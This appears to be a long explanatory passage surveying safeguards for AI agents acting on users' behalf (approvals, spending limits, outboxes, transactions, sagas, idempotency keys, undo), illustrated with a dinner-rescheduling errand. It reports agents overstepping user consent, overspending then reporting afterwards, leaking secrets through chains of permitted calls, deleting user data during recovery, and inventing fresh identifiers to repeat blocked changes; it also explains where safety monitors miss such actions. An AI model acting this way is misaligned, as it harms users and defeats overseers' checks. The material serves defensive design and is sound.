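**Approving a plan in advance.** Ana could approve the whole errand at the start: book a table for four on Saturday with a deposit of up to 60 euros, cancel Friday's table if there is no fee, tell the three friends, and move the calendar entry. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command. But users approve a plan before they know all the details. Ana would be approving a deposit without knowing which restaurant will get it, so the agent has to ask again when an important detail is missing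 or changes.

People also avoid deciding in advance. A third group in Yan's study set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Overall, the group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach, and the study doesn't explain why.

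**Spending limits.** A limit works even when the user is inattentive, if the payment software enforces it. Ma and colleagues recommend a ceiling that the agent can't exceed instead of an alert, which arrives after the money has been spent. In a test of shopping errands in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026), a model with only basic instructions paid when shipping costs pushed the total over budget and reported the excess afterwards. But a limit doesn't stop a bad purchase below it. Ana's limit of 100 euros allows both the deposit and the late cancellation fee, so she could lose 40 euros without the agent exceeding it.

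Since August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used a second model to review the agent's actions and decide when to ask the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls, where injected instructions usually arrive, or the agent's explanations. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

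Its typical mistake is to read the user's permission too broadly. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer on Ana's phone could likewise take "move the dinner" as consent to the 40-euro fee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. However, users may approve an excessive action even when they are asked about it. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven actions that went beyond the task, and users approved them 46% of the time.

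**Delaying the action.** The software can announce an action, wait, and carry it out unless the user cancels, as email apps do when they hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it. The user has to act only when the agent is wrong. But silence then counts as consent, which is dangerous if the user never sees the notice.

Fo, an assistant from the company Wajo, holds certain messages until the user answers. Olieslagers and colleagues, who work at Wajo, tested it in a simulated world with a simulated user. Adding Fo's guardrails raised the share of risky runs in which nothing happened against the user's wishes from 88% to 94%, and hardly changed how many errands it completed. The complete assistant needed 0.82 replies per risky run, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 for models with basic instructions. In most of the messages that Fo's privacy guardrail changed, it removed a detail the user had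 wanted to share.

A delay works for Ana's messages and for cancelling Friday's table, as long as it ends before the cancellation fee applies. It works less well for Saturday's booking, because another guest may take the table while the agent waits.

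## Holding back a task's effects until the whole task is checked

An email app can hold a message for 30 seconds before sending it. Software can similarly hold back the effects of an agent's whole task. It keeps the changes private while the agent works, then checks them all together before letting them take effect. This is useful because some of the harm agents do can't be seen by looking at any single action.

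### Harm that lies in the combination

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a service outage. The agent reads the application's logs, summarises the failures, writes a note about the fix, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. The logs contain an API key, a secret code that gives access to the service. If the key gets into the summary, the Slack message sends it out. Each step looks reasonable, because the agent has to read the logs to find the fault and then tell the engineers about it. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key can miss it if the agent has changed its form, for example by encoding it.

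Ana's phone has the same weakness, since an agent that can read her calendar and message her friends can also tell them about a hospital appointment. Zhao and colleagues, who designed AgenticOS, point out that even a sandboxed agent can leak data through a chain of permitted calls.

How often this happens depends on the model. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues ran an agent with an openly available model 60 times. In 22 of those runs, it went beyond what the user had consented to, although every action passed its own check. A guard based only on the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked the actions together prevented all the violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every kind of combination they tested. *ChainCaps* (2026) used 82 tasks designed to provoke the problem. Across five leading models, attacks succeeded 25 to 68% of the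 time without a defence. A defence that only lets permissions shrink as calls build on one another reduced this to 0 to 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks.

A defence like this needs a record of earlier calls, but it doesn't have to delay their effects. In a case from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a policy allowed a database query and an update to a GitHub project individually, but blocked the update after the query because that would have sent database records to an outside service.

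However, when such a check blocks the fourth call, the first three have already taken effect. If Ana's agent cancels Friday's table and a check then blocks the new booking, she has no table on either night. To avoid this, the software has to delay the cancellation until the rest of the errand has passed its checks.

### What databases guarantee

Databases solved this problem for their own data decades ago with transactions, which make all of a group of changes or none of them. In a bank transfer, for example, the database must either take money from one account and add it to another, or do neither. Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) traced the idea to contract law, where the parties negotiate and a signature then binds all of them or none.

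Gray listed three properties of a transaction: atomicity, consistency and durability. In 1983, Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter added isolation and coined the acronym ACID. The table shows what happens to the four properties when some steps run on other people's servers.

| Property | Guarantee | Data on Ana's phone | Restaurants and friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the steps take effect, or none do. | Possible, if the phone can restore the data | Only if every service cooperates |
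| Consistency | The result obeys the stated rules. | Possible, if software can check the rules | Not at every moment, since Ana may briefly have two tables |
| Isolation | Nobody sees or disturbs half-finished work. | Possible, with a private copy | No, because a restaurant sees a booking as soon as it arrives |
| Durability | A committed change survives a crash. | Yes | Yes, but each service protects only its own records |

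Of the four transaction guarantees, Ana can still count only on durability, and even then her phone may have no record of what a restaurant has stored.

Gray distinguished "protected" actions, which the system can undo, from "real" ones, which it can't, such as paying out cash from a machine. He compared a database's log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth, which led him back to the entrance but didn't bring the Minotaur back to life. Likewise, the system can't undo a message that Ana's friends have read.

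In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) adapt all four properties to agents. An agent may take different steps each time it does a task, so they place conditions on the committed result instead of on the steps. If a task fails, they promise to roll back or compensate for only the recoverable effects. Their agent did 10.6% better than leading agents, including Claude Code, on standard benchmarks. But it analyses data in a workspace it controls, where failed attempts are easy to discard.

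### How Cordon holds a task back

Cordon, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, treats everything an agent does for one task as a single transaction. It intercepts each tool call after the model has chosen the arguments but before the tool runs, and then works as follows:

1. Changes to files go to a shadow copy. If the agent reads a file again, it sees its own edits, but the real file stays as it was.
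2. Actions that reach the outside world, such as messages, wait in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content and any approval that the action needs.
3. Cordon gives every result an identifier and builds a graph of which results influenced which later actions. In the outage example, the graph leads from the log to the summary and from the summary to the Slack message. The links remain even if the summary shares no words with the log.
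4. Before anything takes effect, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and the graph together.
5. If the task passes, Cordon commits it by copying the changes to the real files and releasing the outbox. If the task fails, Cordon aborts it and discards both.

Chen and colleagues write the rule for committing a task *T* as

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

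where *C*ₜ = (*I*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

Here *E* stands for the outward actions, *W* for the files the agent has written and *D* for those it has deleted. *C*ₜ combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*. In words, Cordon may commit a task only if the task meets the current conditions, every outward action is still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore every file the agent has changed or deleted.

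The time *t* matters because people change their minds. If Ana decides halfway through the errand that she prefers Sunday, the check has to use her new preference.

The conditions also forbid any path in the graph from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Untrusted content can't justify a sensitive change without further validation, and each approval covers one action and one destination for a limited time.

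Outboxes are older than AI agents, and *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (Helland, 2017) explains why programmers use them. If a program sends a message during a transaction that then aborts, the message has still gone out, but the program has no record of sending it. *Mnemosyne* (2026) applies the same principle to plans written by AI. The model can only propose an action. Fixed code decides whether to commit it, and outward effects leave the outbox only after the commit, so everything that reaches the outside world is already in the log.

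### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. The tasks involved coding, service outages, documents, office work, customer support and data analysis, but none were phone tasks.

| Protection | Stopped before commit | Noticed only afterwards | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Adapters modelled on existing defences | 14 | 5 | 26 |
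| Cordon | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The design of the comparison favours Cordon. The adapters imitate kinds of defence instead of running complete products, and Chen and colleagues tested each workflow against only one kind, although a real system might combine several. They also defined violations by Cordon's own rules. The perfect score shows that Cordon can enforce its rules on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about harm that the rules don't describe.

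One of the workflows resembles the accidents with lecture notes and home directories. An agent issued a cleanup command that would have deleted many files inside a folder it was allowed to use. A sandbox would have permitted the command because it affected only that folder. Cordon ran it on the shadow copy, found that it deleted more files than the policy allowed, and discarded the copy, leaving the real files unchanged.

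In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to undo local changes, left no differences in the files, and let the task resume every time. The restore command of Git, a common tool for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the task couldn't resume in any of the trials.

Excluding time spent waiting for approvals, the workflows took 24.6 to 27.9% less time with Cordon than without it. They also used 23.6 to 28.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to stopping dangerous runs before the agent did more work. All 45 workflows were dangerous, so ordinary tasks would probably not get the same benefit. Cordon's own work took more than a fifth of the measured time, which could slow harmless tasks. With the waits included and a person approving every request, the average time rose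 from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

Cordon requested at most 45 approvals in the 45 workflows, or about one per task. An agent that asks before every step would request far more, and with Cordon the person deciding can see the whole task. On two collections of harmless tasks, agents with Cordon did about as well as agents without it.

### What a check of the whole task can still miss

Chen and colleagues state that Cordon's guarantees apply only to actions that pass through it and have effects it can observe. The guarantees may not cover an unsupported plugin or a service that changes by itself. In such cases, Cordon can only keep a record to help with audit and compensation.

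The prototype runs on macOS and Linux. It copies the working folder before it runs a command, so large folders make it slower. The slowdown may be acceptable on a laptop. On a phone, the operating system keeps each app's data separate, so an agent app can't make a shadow copy of a restaurant app's data without help from that app or the system.

Pandey and colleagues describe a leak that even a complete record of one task doesn't reveal. A user lets a scheduling assistant tell her coworkers when she is free, but not why she is busy. If the assistant offers different times when a busy hour is a confidential interview than when it is an ordinary meeting, its choice gives away something about the reason. Every time it offers really is free, so a reviewer can detect the leak only by comparing two runs that are identical except for the reason.

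In their proof, any single run complies with the rule when taken alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't catch this kind of leak. A monitor could block every message after the agent has read a private reason, but that would also block most legitimate messages. Nine language models almost always approved the actions when shown them one at a time, but flagged the problem when shown both runs. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs, and Cordon also checks one task at a time.

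### Ana's dinner in an outbox

Suppose Ana's phone holds back every outward action. The agent can still search for tables immediately, and it finds one at Trattoria Verde for 20:00 on Saturday. When it tries to book the table, the request goes into the outbox.

The method fails here because the agent can't tell Ana's friends the new time until the restaurant has answered, and the restaurant can't answer a request that is still in the outbox. The table may already be taken, or the restaurant may offer 20:30 instead. The agent could assume that the booking will succeed and write the messages anyway. But if the software then approves the task and releases everything, the restaurant may reply that it is full when the friends have already read about the dinner and Friday's table is gone.

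The outbox also delays actions, so another guest may take Saturday's table, or the fee for cancelling Friday's may start to apply.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by holding back only some actions. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and then sends a confirmation email. The system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, which gives the agent the real responses it needs to continue. It holds the email until the rest of the task has succeeded, and tells the agent that the email is queued. An agent can usually carry on without a reply to an email.

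For Ana, this approach would lead to the following plan:

| Step | When it takes effect | If the agent abandons the errand |
|---|---|---|
| Book Saturday's table | Immediately, once Ana has approved the deposit | The agent cancels it, with a full refund until Friday noon. |
| Move the calendar entry | After the check, from a private copy | The phone discards the copy. |
| Cancel Friday's table | After the check | Ana keeps the table. |
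| Message three friends | After the check | The friends receive nothing. |

The final check now uses the restaurant's actual answer, including the time and the deposit. However, the restaurant sees a booking that Ana may not keep, and she has to pay 60 euros before she knows the whole errand will go through.

Atomix depends on correct labels. Mohammadi and colleagues tested it with 500 tasks in which the agent should not send an email, for example because another step had failed or timed out. They built simplified versions of the competing methods for the same test:

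| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Reversing completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix with the email in the right class | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails it was supposed to send. Reversing completed steps works badly here because nobody can unsend an email. With the wrong label, Atomix did worse than restarting from a checkpoint, which is another reason to treat an unlabelled action as irreversible.

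Isolation matters if Ana uses one agent on her phone and another on her laptop. In another test, four agents worked on the same orders, and some tried to cancel an order while others tried to change its address. Locking the order only during each call led to almost five conflicts per run, because an agent could read the order, make a plan, and act after another agent had changed it. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs. It makes an agent start again if the data the agent has read changes before it commits. But this protects Ana only from agents that work through Atomix, so her sister could still edit the shared calendar after an agent has read it and before the agent commits.

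At the end of the errand, Atomix still has to release the plan's irreversible actions one after another, so it may cancel Friday's table and then fail to deliver the messages. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no software on the agent's side can prevent this, because the outside services would have to support a way of committing together.

### Two-phase commit and holds

Databases on different computers can commit together by using a procedure called two-phase commit. One computer acts as the coordinator:

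1. The coordinator asks every participant to prepare. A participant that answers "yes" saves the change, locks the data it needs, and promises to follow the coordinator's decision even if it crashes in the meantime.
2. If every participant has answered "yes", the coordinator tells them all to commit. If any has answered "no", it tells them all to abort.

Ana's phone could be the coordinator for her errand, but both restaurants, the messaging service and the calendar would have to take part. If her battery died after the first phase, the restaurants would have to keep the tables locked until the phone was back on.

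Helland writes that two-phase commit blocks when a machine fails, unless the machines have special protection against failures. Applications also often span organisations that don't trust one another, and developers rarely attempt such transactions across more than a few computers. Richardson (2017), in slides for software developers, adds that two-phase commit needs at least four messages per participant and that its locks slow everyone down. A restaurant, for example, has little reason to let a stranger's phone lock its tables indefinitely.

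A hold requires much less cooperation. The provider reserves something, waits for the customer to confirm, and releases the reservation if the customer cancels or the provider's own time limit runs out. Enterprise Integration Patterns, a reference site about connecting software systems, calls this a "tentative operation". Programmers also call it "try-confirm-cancel".

With a hold, the errand could run like this:

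1. On Wednesday afternoon, the agent asks Trattoria Verde to hold a table for four until 19:00 that day.
2. The restaurant replies that it is holding a table for Saturday at 20:00 and requires a deposit of 60 euros.
3. The software checks the whole errand, and Ana approves the deposit.
4. The agent confirms the table and pays.
5. Once the restaurant has accepted, the agent cancels Friday's table, messages the friends and moves the calendar entry.

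If Ana refuses or doesn't answer, the hold expires. She keeps Friday's table and pays nothing.

The time limit solves the problem of the dead battery, because the restaurant can give the table to someone else at 19:00. But it also makes the guarantee weaker than in two-phase commit, where a participant that has promised to commit can't back out. A hold can expire a minute before the confirmation arrives, so the agent has to wait until step 5 to cancel Friday's table.

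A restaurant that doesn't offer holds may offer refundable bookings, which achieve nearly the same thing. Ana has to pay the deposit first and get it back if the errand fails, but she knows the table is hers.

The phone may also send a confirmation and never receive a reply. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives this case its own outcome, "indeterminate", alongside "commit" and "deny". "Indeterminate" means the action may have happened but the agent has no valid receipt.

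*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains that an agent's record and an outside tool generally can't share one atomic transaction. Its design first saves a note that the agent is about to act. It then sends a unique key with the call and marks the action as committed only when a receipt with the same key comes back. *Agent libOS* (2026) also prepares an action in its own records before contacting the provider, then settles the result afterwards. It describes its guarantee for sending the action as deliberately weaker than a commit that covers both its records and the provider.

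### Snapshots and trial runs

Another approach lets the agent act immediately but ensures that the system can undo its actions later. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves snapshots of an agent's files and running programs, along with the agent's position in the list of calls to outside services. To return to a snapshot, it reverses the later outside calls, most recent first, and then restores the files and programs. The model keeps its memory of the failed attempt so that it can try something else. In tests on system and database administration, *Planarian* added 1 to 3% to the completion time.

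Many services that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol have no snapshots or undo function, so Planarian has to create its own undo, for example by saving a database's old rows before changing them. The prototype can do this only for SQL, the standard language for databases. It blocks any outside call that it can't reverse, so it would never message Ana's friends. It also assumes that nobody else changes the data in the meantime, which isn't true of a calendar she shares with her sister.

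Guo and colleagues point out that systems like Cordon can't undo an action once it has left the outbox. An agent on a laptop could use snapshots for files and an outbox for messages.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents a simpler tool for files on Linux. An agent can open several branches of a folder, try a different solution in each, and commit the best one. The tool stores only the differences between branches, so opening a branch takes about the same time however large the folder is. The paper also proposes a new Linux function that would let the operating system manage the programs running in each branch and accept only the first branch to commit.

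Some developers run actions provisionally to save time. In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a small, fast model guesses which calls a larger model will make and runs them in advance. The software adds them to the task's official history when they match the larger model's choices. *AOSpec* (2026) runs the guesses in isolated copies of the agent's environment and keeps a result only if the action and the starting state were both right. Running guesses early is safe for files in a copied folder, but not for Ana's bookings, because a restaurant would treat a guessed booking as real.

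### Attempts on phones

Snapshots are harder to use on a phone. *PrecogUI* (2026) describes a screen-automation agent that restores saved states only in emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on a computer. Otherwise, the agent can press Back, Close or Home and check whether the screen looks right again. The paper does not claim that the agent can restore a real phone after an action has affected the outside world.

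*MobileExplorer* (2026) runs on live phones. If the Back button doesn't lead to the right screen, the agent goes to the home screen and repeats the taps that originally led to the right one. This restores its place in an app, but any message it sent along the way stays sent. If one of the taps placed an order, repeating it could place a second one.

Performing a task in reverse has limits too. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a collection of tests for phone agents, resets the phone by having an agent undo each task, for example by switching a message filter off again. But the agent can't reverse "mark all as read", because afterwards nothing shows which messages had been unread.

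*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses screen automation on websites, Linux desktops and a simulated phone. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same. For Ana, the dinner should move to Saturday and her other appointments should stay where they are. After the agent has acted, a separate model checks new screenshots before the system reports success. The check can therefore detect damage but not prevent it.

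In trials that required restoring an earlier state, Yang and colleagues' system succeeded in four of six, while two ordinary agents failed in all eight of theirs. The system met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for the ordinary agents, but took more than twice as long. Yang and colleagues say the system can't roll back other companies' apps atomically.

An operating system would be a better place for this kind of safeguard, since it has access to every app's data. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) modifies Android for AI agents. It tracks private data as it moves between apps, requires approval for purchases, keeps an audit trail and gives agents a sandbox that the system can reset. But the published design has no way to commit or roll back a task that involves several apps.

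### What platforms and protocols offer

Commercial phones don't offer one either. An Android session groups an agent's calls only for consent, and Apple's confirmations and hooks apply to one action at a time.

The Model Context Protocol has no transaction that groups several calls. According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026), a server can offer an agent three kinds of thing: tools, resources such as documents, and prompts.

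*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents that work together on behalf of different people. Each session must use one of two modes, chosen at the start. In the first, agents make changes and report them afterwards. In the second, they propose a change and wait for a coordinator's permission before making it. The paper recommends the second mode for work between different organisations. Permission doesn't guarantee that the change will succeed, and the agent has to report separately once it has made the change.

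Developers can build holds without waiting for a new standard. A restaurant's server could offer three ordinary tools named `hold_table`, `confirm_table` and `release_table`. The first could return a result like this:

```json
{
  "hold_id": "verde-731",
  "table_for": 4,
  "time": "Saturday 20:00",
  "deposit_eur": 60,
  "expires": "Wednesday 19:00"
}
```

The agent would include `hold_id` when it confirms or releases the table, as it would include a shopping basket's identifier. But each restaurant could choose its own names and time limits, and no protocol field would show that the three tools belong together. The agent would have to infer that from their descriptions, or its developer would have to write separate code for each restaurant.

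## Recovering when a task fails halfway

According to Chen and colleagues, Cordon can't undo an action once it has left the device. Ana's agent reaches this point early because it has to book Saturday's table before it can do much else. If a later step fails, deleting the booking from the phone's records won't free the table or return the 60 euros. The agent has to cancel with the restaurant or find a way to finish the errand.

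### Sagas

In 1987, the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a way to handle tasks that run for too long to keep data locked. They called such a task a saga. Each step takes effect immediately, and each has a compensating step that makes up for it. If a step fails, the software compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. When the fourth step of a saga fails, the whole sequence is

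*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁,

where each *T* is a completed step and each *C* is its compensation.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to an agent that books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home. If the hotel in Cologne is full, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that opens an account with a shop and orders something through it has to cancel the order before it closes the account.

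A compensating step can also fail, for example because the hotel's website is down. The software needs to save a list of completed and compensated steps so that it can carry on after a crash and tell the user about anything it couldn't cancel.

### The point of no return

Some steps, such as giving up Friday's table, have no reliable compensation. A saga can still include such a step, which software developers call the pivot, if every later step is retriable, meaning that the software can safely repeat it and it will eventually succeed. If a step fails before the pivot, the agent can compensate for the completed steps, but after the pivot it has to finish the remaining ones.

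| Step | Role | If the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Book Saturday's table | Compensable | Ana keeps Friday's table. |
| Cancel Friday's table | Pivot | The agent tries again, or cancels Saturday's table. |
| Message three friends | Retriable | The agent sends the messages later. |
| Move the calendar entry | Retriable | The agent moves it later. |

Ana originally listed cancelling Friday's table as the agent's first step. That order puts the pivot before the step most likely to fail, so if Trattoria Verde is full, she has no table.

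A rough calculation shows how much the order matters. Suppose the second restaurant step fails 10% of the time in either order, and having no table would be as bad for Ana as losing 100 euros. She pays the same in either order if the errand succeeds, so the calculation includes only what she loses when it fails.

| When the agent acts | Expected loss if it cancels Friday first | Expected loss if it books Saturday first |
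|---|---|---|
| Before Thursday 18:00 | 10% × 100 = 10 euros | 0 euros |
| Thursday 18:00 to Friday 12:00 | 10% × (100 + 40) = 14 euros | 0 euros |
| After Friday 12:00 | 10% × (100 + 40) = 14 euros | 10% × 60 = 6 euros |

If the agent books Saturday's table first, it can cancel that booking for a full refund until Friday noon. After that, cancelling Saturday's table costs 60 euros, while cancelling Friday's costs only the 40-euro fee, so the agent should keep trying to cancel Friday's table instead of giving up Saturday's. This makes the Saturday booking the pivot in practice, and Ana needs to know that before she approves the deposit.

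Booking first is still better after Friday noon, unless Ana would rather have no table than lose 20 euros. The assumption that both steps fail equally often favors cancelling first, since a restaurant is more likely to refuse a booking than a cancellation.

Stopping an agent can also cause a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an agent that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then asks the letting agency's agent which documents it needs. That agent demands a complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly blocks this and ends the task, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

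Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should let the user choose between the losses before it stops. They suggest a short summary of what the agent has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what is irreversible. If Ana's errand got stuck at 11:00 on Friday, the summary could look like this:

- **Completed:** The agent booked a table at Trattoria Verde for Saturday and paid 60 euros.
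- **Undone:** Nothing.
- **Pending:** Friday's restaurant isn't responding. Cancelling there costs 40 euros. Your friends don't know about the change.
- **Irreversible:** The deposit, from 12:00 today.

They also propose attaching the compensating action to the permission. If Ana's agent passed a booking task to another company's agent, that agent would also receive the instructions for cancelling the booking. They haven't tested this design, and they worry that easy recovery could tempt developers to weaken the checks that prevent mistakes.

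### When nobody knows whether a step worked

Suppose the agent sends the booking to Trattoria Verde and gets no reply within 30 seconds. The request may have got lost, the restaurant's system may still be working on it, or the restaurant may have booked the table and its reply got lost. If the agent sends the request again, Ana may end up with two tables and two deposits.

The usual remedy is to make the booking idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once:

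1. Before the first attempt, the phone creates a unique idempotency key for this booking and saves it.
2. The phone sends the key along with the request.
3. The restaurant stores the key with the result.
4. If no reply comes, the phone repeats the request with the same key. The restaurant recognises the key and returns the stored result without booking a second table.

If the restaurant doesn't accept keys, the agent may be able to look up Ana's bookings before it tries again. This is less reliable, because the lookup can find nothing while the original request is still on its way, and a new request could then create a second booking. If the restaurant offers neither method, the agent should ask Ana to call the restaurant. In every case, Friday's table has to stay booked until the agent knows whether the original request succeeded.

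*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from faults by running each task twice, once normally and once with a fault. In the main test, a simulated service made the change but the confirmation got lost. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks when there was no fault, but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Software that simply repeated failed calls duplicated a change in 53.3% of trials.

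Newer models didn't solve the problem. With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered in 21.5% of the cases they could otherwise handle. A timeout doesn't show whether the service made the change, however capable the model is.

Adding idempotency keys raised the newer models' recovery rate only to 33.2%, because just three of the 12 test tasks used services that recognised the keys. When Sah and colleagues added key support to the services in all 12 tasks, the rate rose to 97.2%, with no duplicates. A key therefore protects Ana only if the restaurant's system recognises it.

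The best method also depends on when the fault occurs. On four tasks that allowed the comparison, the newer models recovered at these rates:

| Time of the fault | Retry | Retry with a key | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 46% | 75% |

A fault partway through is the hardest case because the service has done only some of the work. Checking first helped in only one of the four tasks. In the other three, the agent either couldn't see the partial change or had no permitted way to repair it. Sah and colleagues added the check-first method after their main study, so its results are more tentative.

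### Why the model shouldn't create the key

Idempotency keys work only if a repeated request carries the same key as the original. Models don't reliably reuse keys, so the method can fail if a developer lets the model write the key as an argument.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied what happens when an agent's own code fails halfway, without artificially introduced faults. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which agents write short programs to shop, send messages and manage files. For example, a program might add an item to a basket and create an address, then fail when placing the order. In 70.6% of 1,897 such failures, the agent rewrote the program and issued the earlier changes again.

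The researchers examined a sample of 200 cases and compared the apps' databases before and after. They estimate that 24.6% of confirmed half-finished programs led to a harmful recovery. Of the 30 harmful recoveries they found, 20 duplicated something, four deleted the user's data and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product the user hadn't asked for. Almost all the confirmed cases involved one shopping app, and only nine of the 200 used models from 2026, so the rate may not apply to current phone agents.

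In a small trial with 17 of these cases, Trofimov and Novikov had a model label each operation with an identifier. This didn't detectably reduce the harm, even when the software allowed only labelled changes. When the software reported that an identifier was already in use, the model made up a new one and repeated the operation. The trial used only one small model and one prompt, but the researchers cite another experiment in which agents changed the identifier in 29 of 66 recoveries.

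Software could instead calculate the key from the content of the call, so that identical requests get the same key. In the recorded runs, this would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 runs it would also have matched changes the task needed. For example, an agent that has emptied a basket may have to add the same product again.

The program that tracks Ana's errand is the safest source of the key. It can assign one key to "book Saturday's table" and reuse it however often the model rewrites the call. If Ana later wants a second table for four on the same evening, that is a new step with a new key. If the agent changes the restaurant or the time, the program should find out what happened to the old request before sending the new one.

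Keys don't prevent the other harmful recoveries, because a wrong order or a deletion may not repeat an earlier call. In the 195 sampled cases that the researchers could judge, a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all the harm. Trofimov and Novikov recommend limiting what an agent may change during recovery and comparing the result with the user's request.

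### Undoing without erasing newer work

Recovery can also destroy work that the agent didn't do. In three of the AppWorld cases, the agent cleaned up after a failure by emptying a shopping basket that the user had filled before the task began, when it should have removed only the items it had added.

The same care applies to Ana's shared calendar. Before the agent moves the dinner, the software has to save the original entry. Afterwards, it saves the entry as the agent left it. An undo can then follow this rule:

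```
if the current entry matches the one the agent left
    write back the original
otherwise
    keep the current entry and look at what has changed
```

The calendar service has to make the comparison and the change in one operation, or Ana's sister could edit the entry in between.

Suppose an agent moves a dinner from Friday to Saturday in a user's calendar, and her sister then adds the address of Saturday's restaurant, Trattoria Verde. If the rest of the task fails, the software could undo the date change and keep the address, but Friday's dinner would then show the address of Saturday's restaurant. A program that checks only for conflicting edits would miss this because the date and the address are separate fields. The sister's edit makes sense only if the dinner is on Saturday, so the software should ask before it moves the entry back.

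*Mnemosyne* blocks a compensating step if later work that is still in effect depends on the step it would reverse. For instance, it won't reverse a reservation while shipped goods still depend on it. This works only if the system has recorded the dependency, and Ana's phone has no record of why her sister added the address.

Changes can be harder to separate when several agents make them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others that have acted since. If Ana's laptop agent has already ordered a taxi to Saturday's restaurant, her phone agent can't safely cancel the table on its own.

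The agent's memory also has to match the restored data. If the phone moves the entry back to Friday but the model's conversation still contains "dinner moved to Saturday", the model may tell the friends the wrong day. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the model's context and the environment at the same moments, so the agent can return to an earlier point in both. The agent also receives information from the failed attempt, which can keep it from repeating the mistake.

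### From undo written by models to undo run by code

Agent systems differ in how much of the recovery they leave to the model. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) relied on it heavily in *GoEX*. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than a proposed action, so the system should act first and let the user undo it. The model writes each action together with its reversal, unless the developer has supplied the reversal. For files and databases, GoEX can test both on a copy, or restore a saved version instead of running the reversal. For actions it can't undo, GoEX restricts the agent's access in advance, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

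GoEX records which reversals worked, which Patil and colleagues say allows the model "to be wrong at most once". That may be acceptable for renaming a file, but Ana wouldn't want that one mistake to be in her bank transfer. The paper describes the design but reports no test results.

SagaLLM adds a saved record of completed actions and their dependencies. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four planning problems, such as getting wedding guests to a photo session. In one, an accident near the airport at 13:00 slows traffic. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had a driver leave for the airport at about 13:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM's record is meant to prevent a model from contradicting completed actions like this. The tests used schedules instead of real bookings, and the models are now old. OpenAI's o1 found a workable plan without SagaLLM.

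*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles recovery outside the model's reasoning. The software logs every tool call. After a failure, it retries the call if the problem looks temporary, then searches for an alternative tool, and finally runs the compensating steps from the log. It reports what it has undone to the model, so the model doesn't have to work this out.

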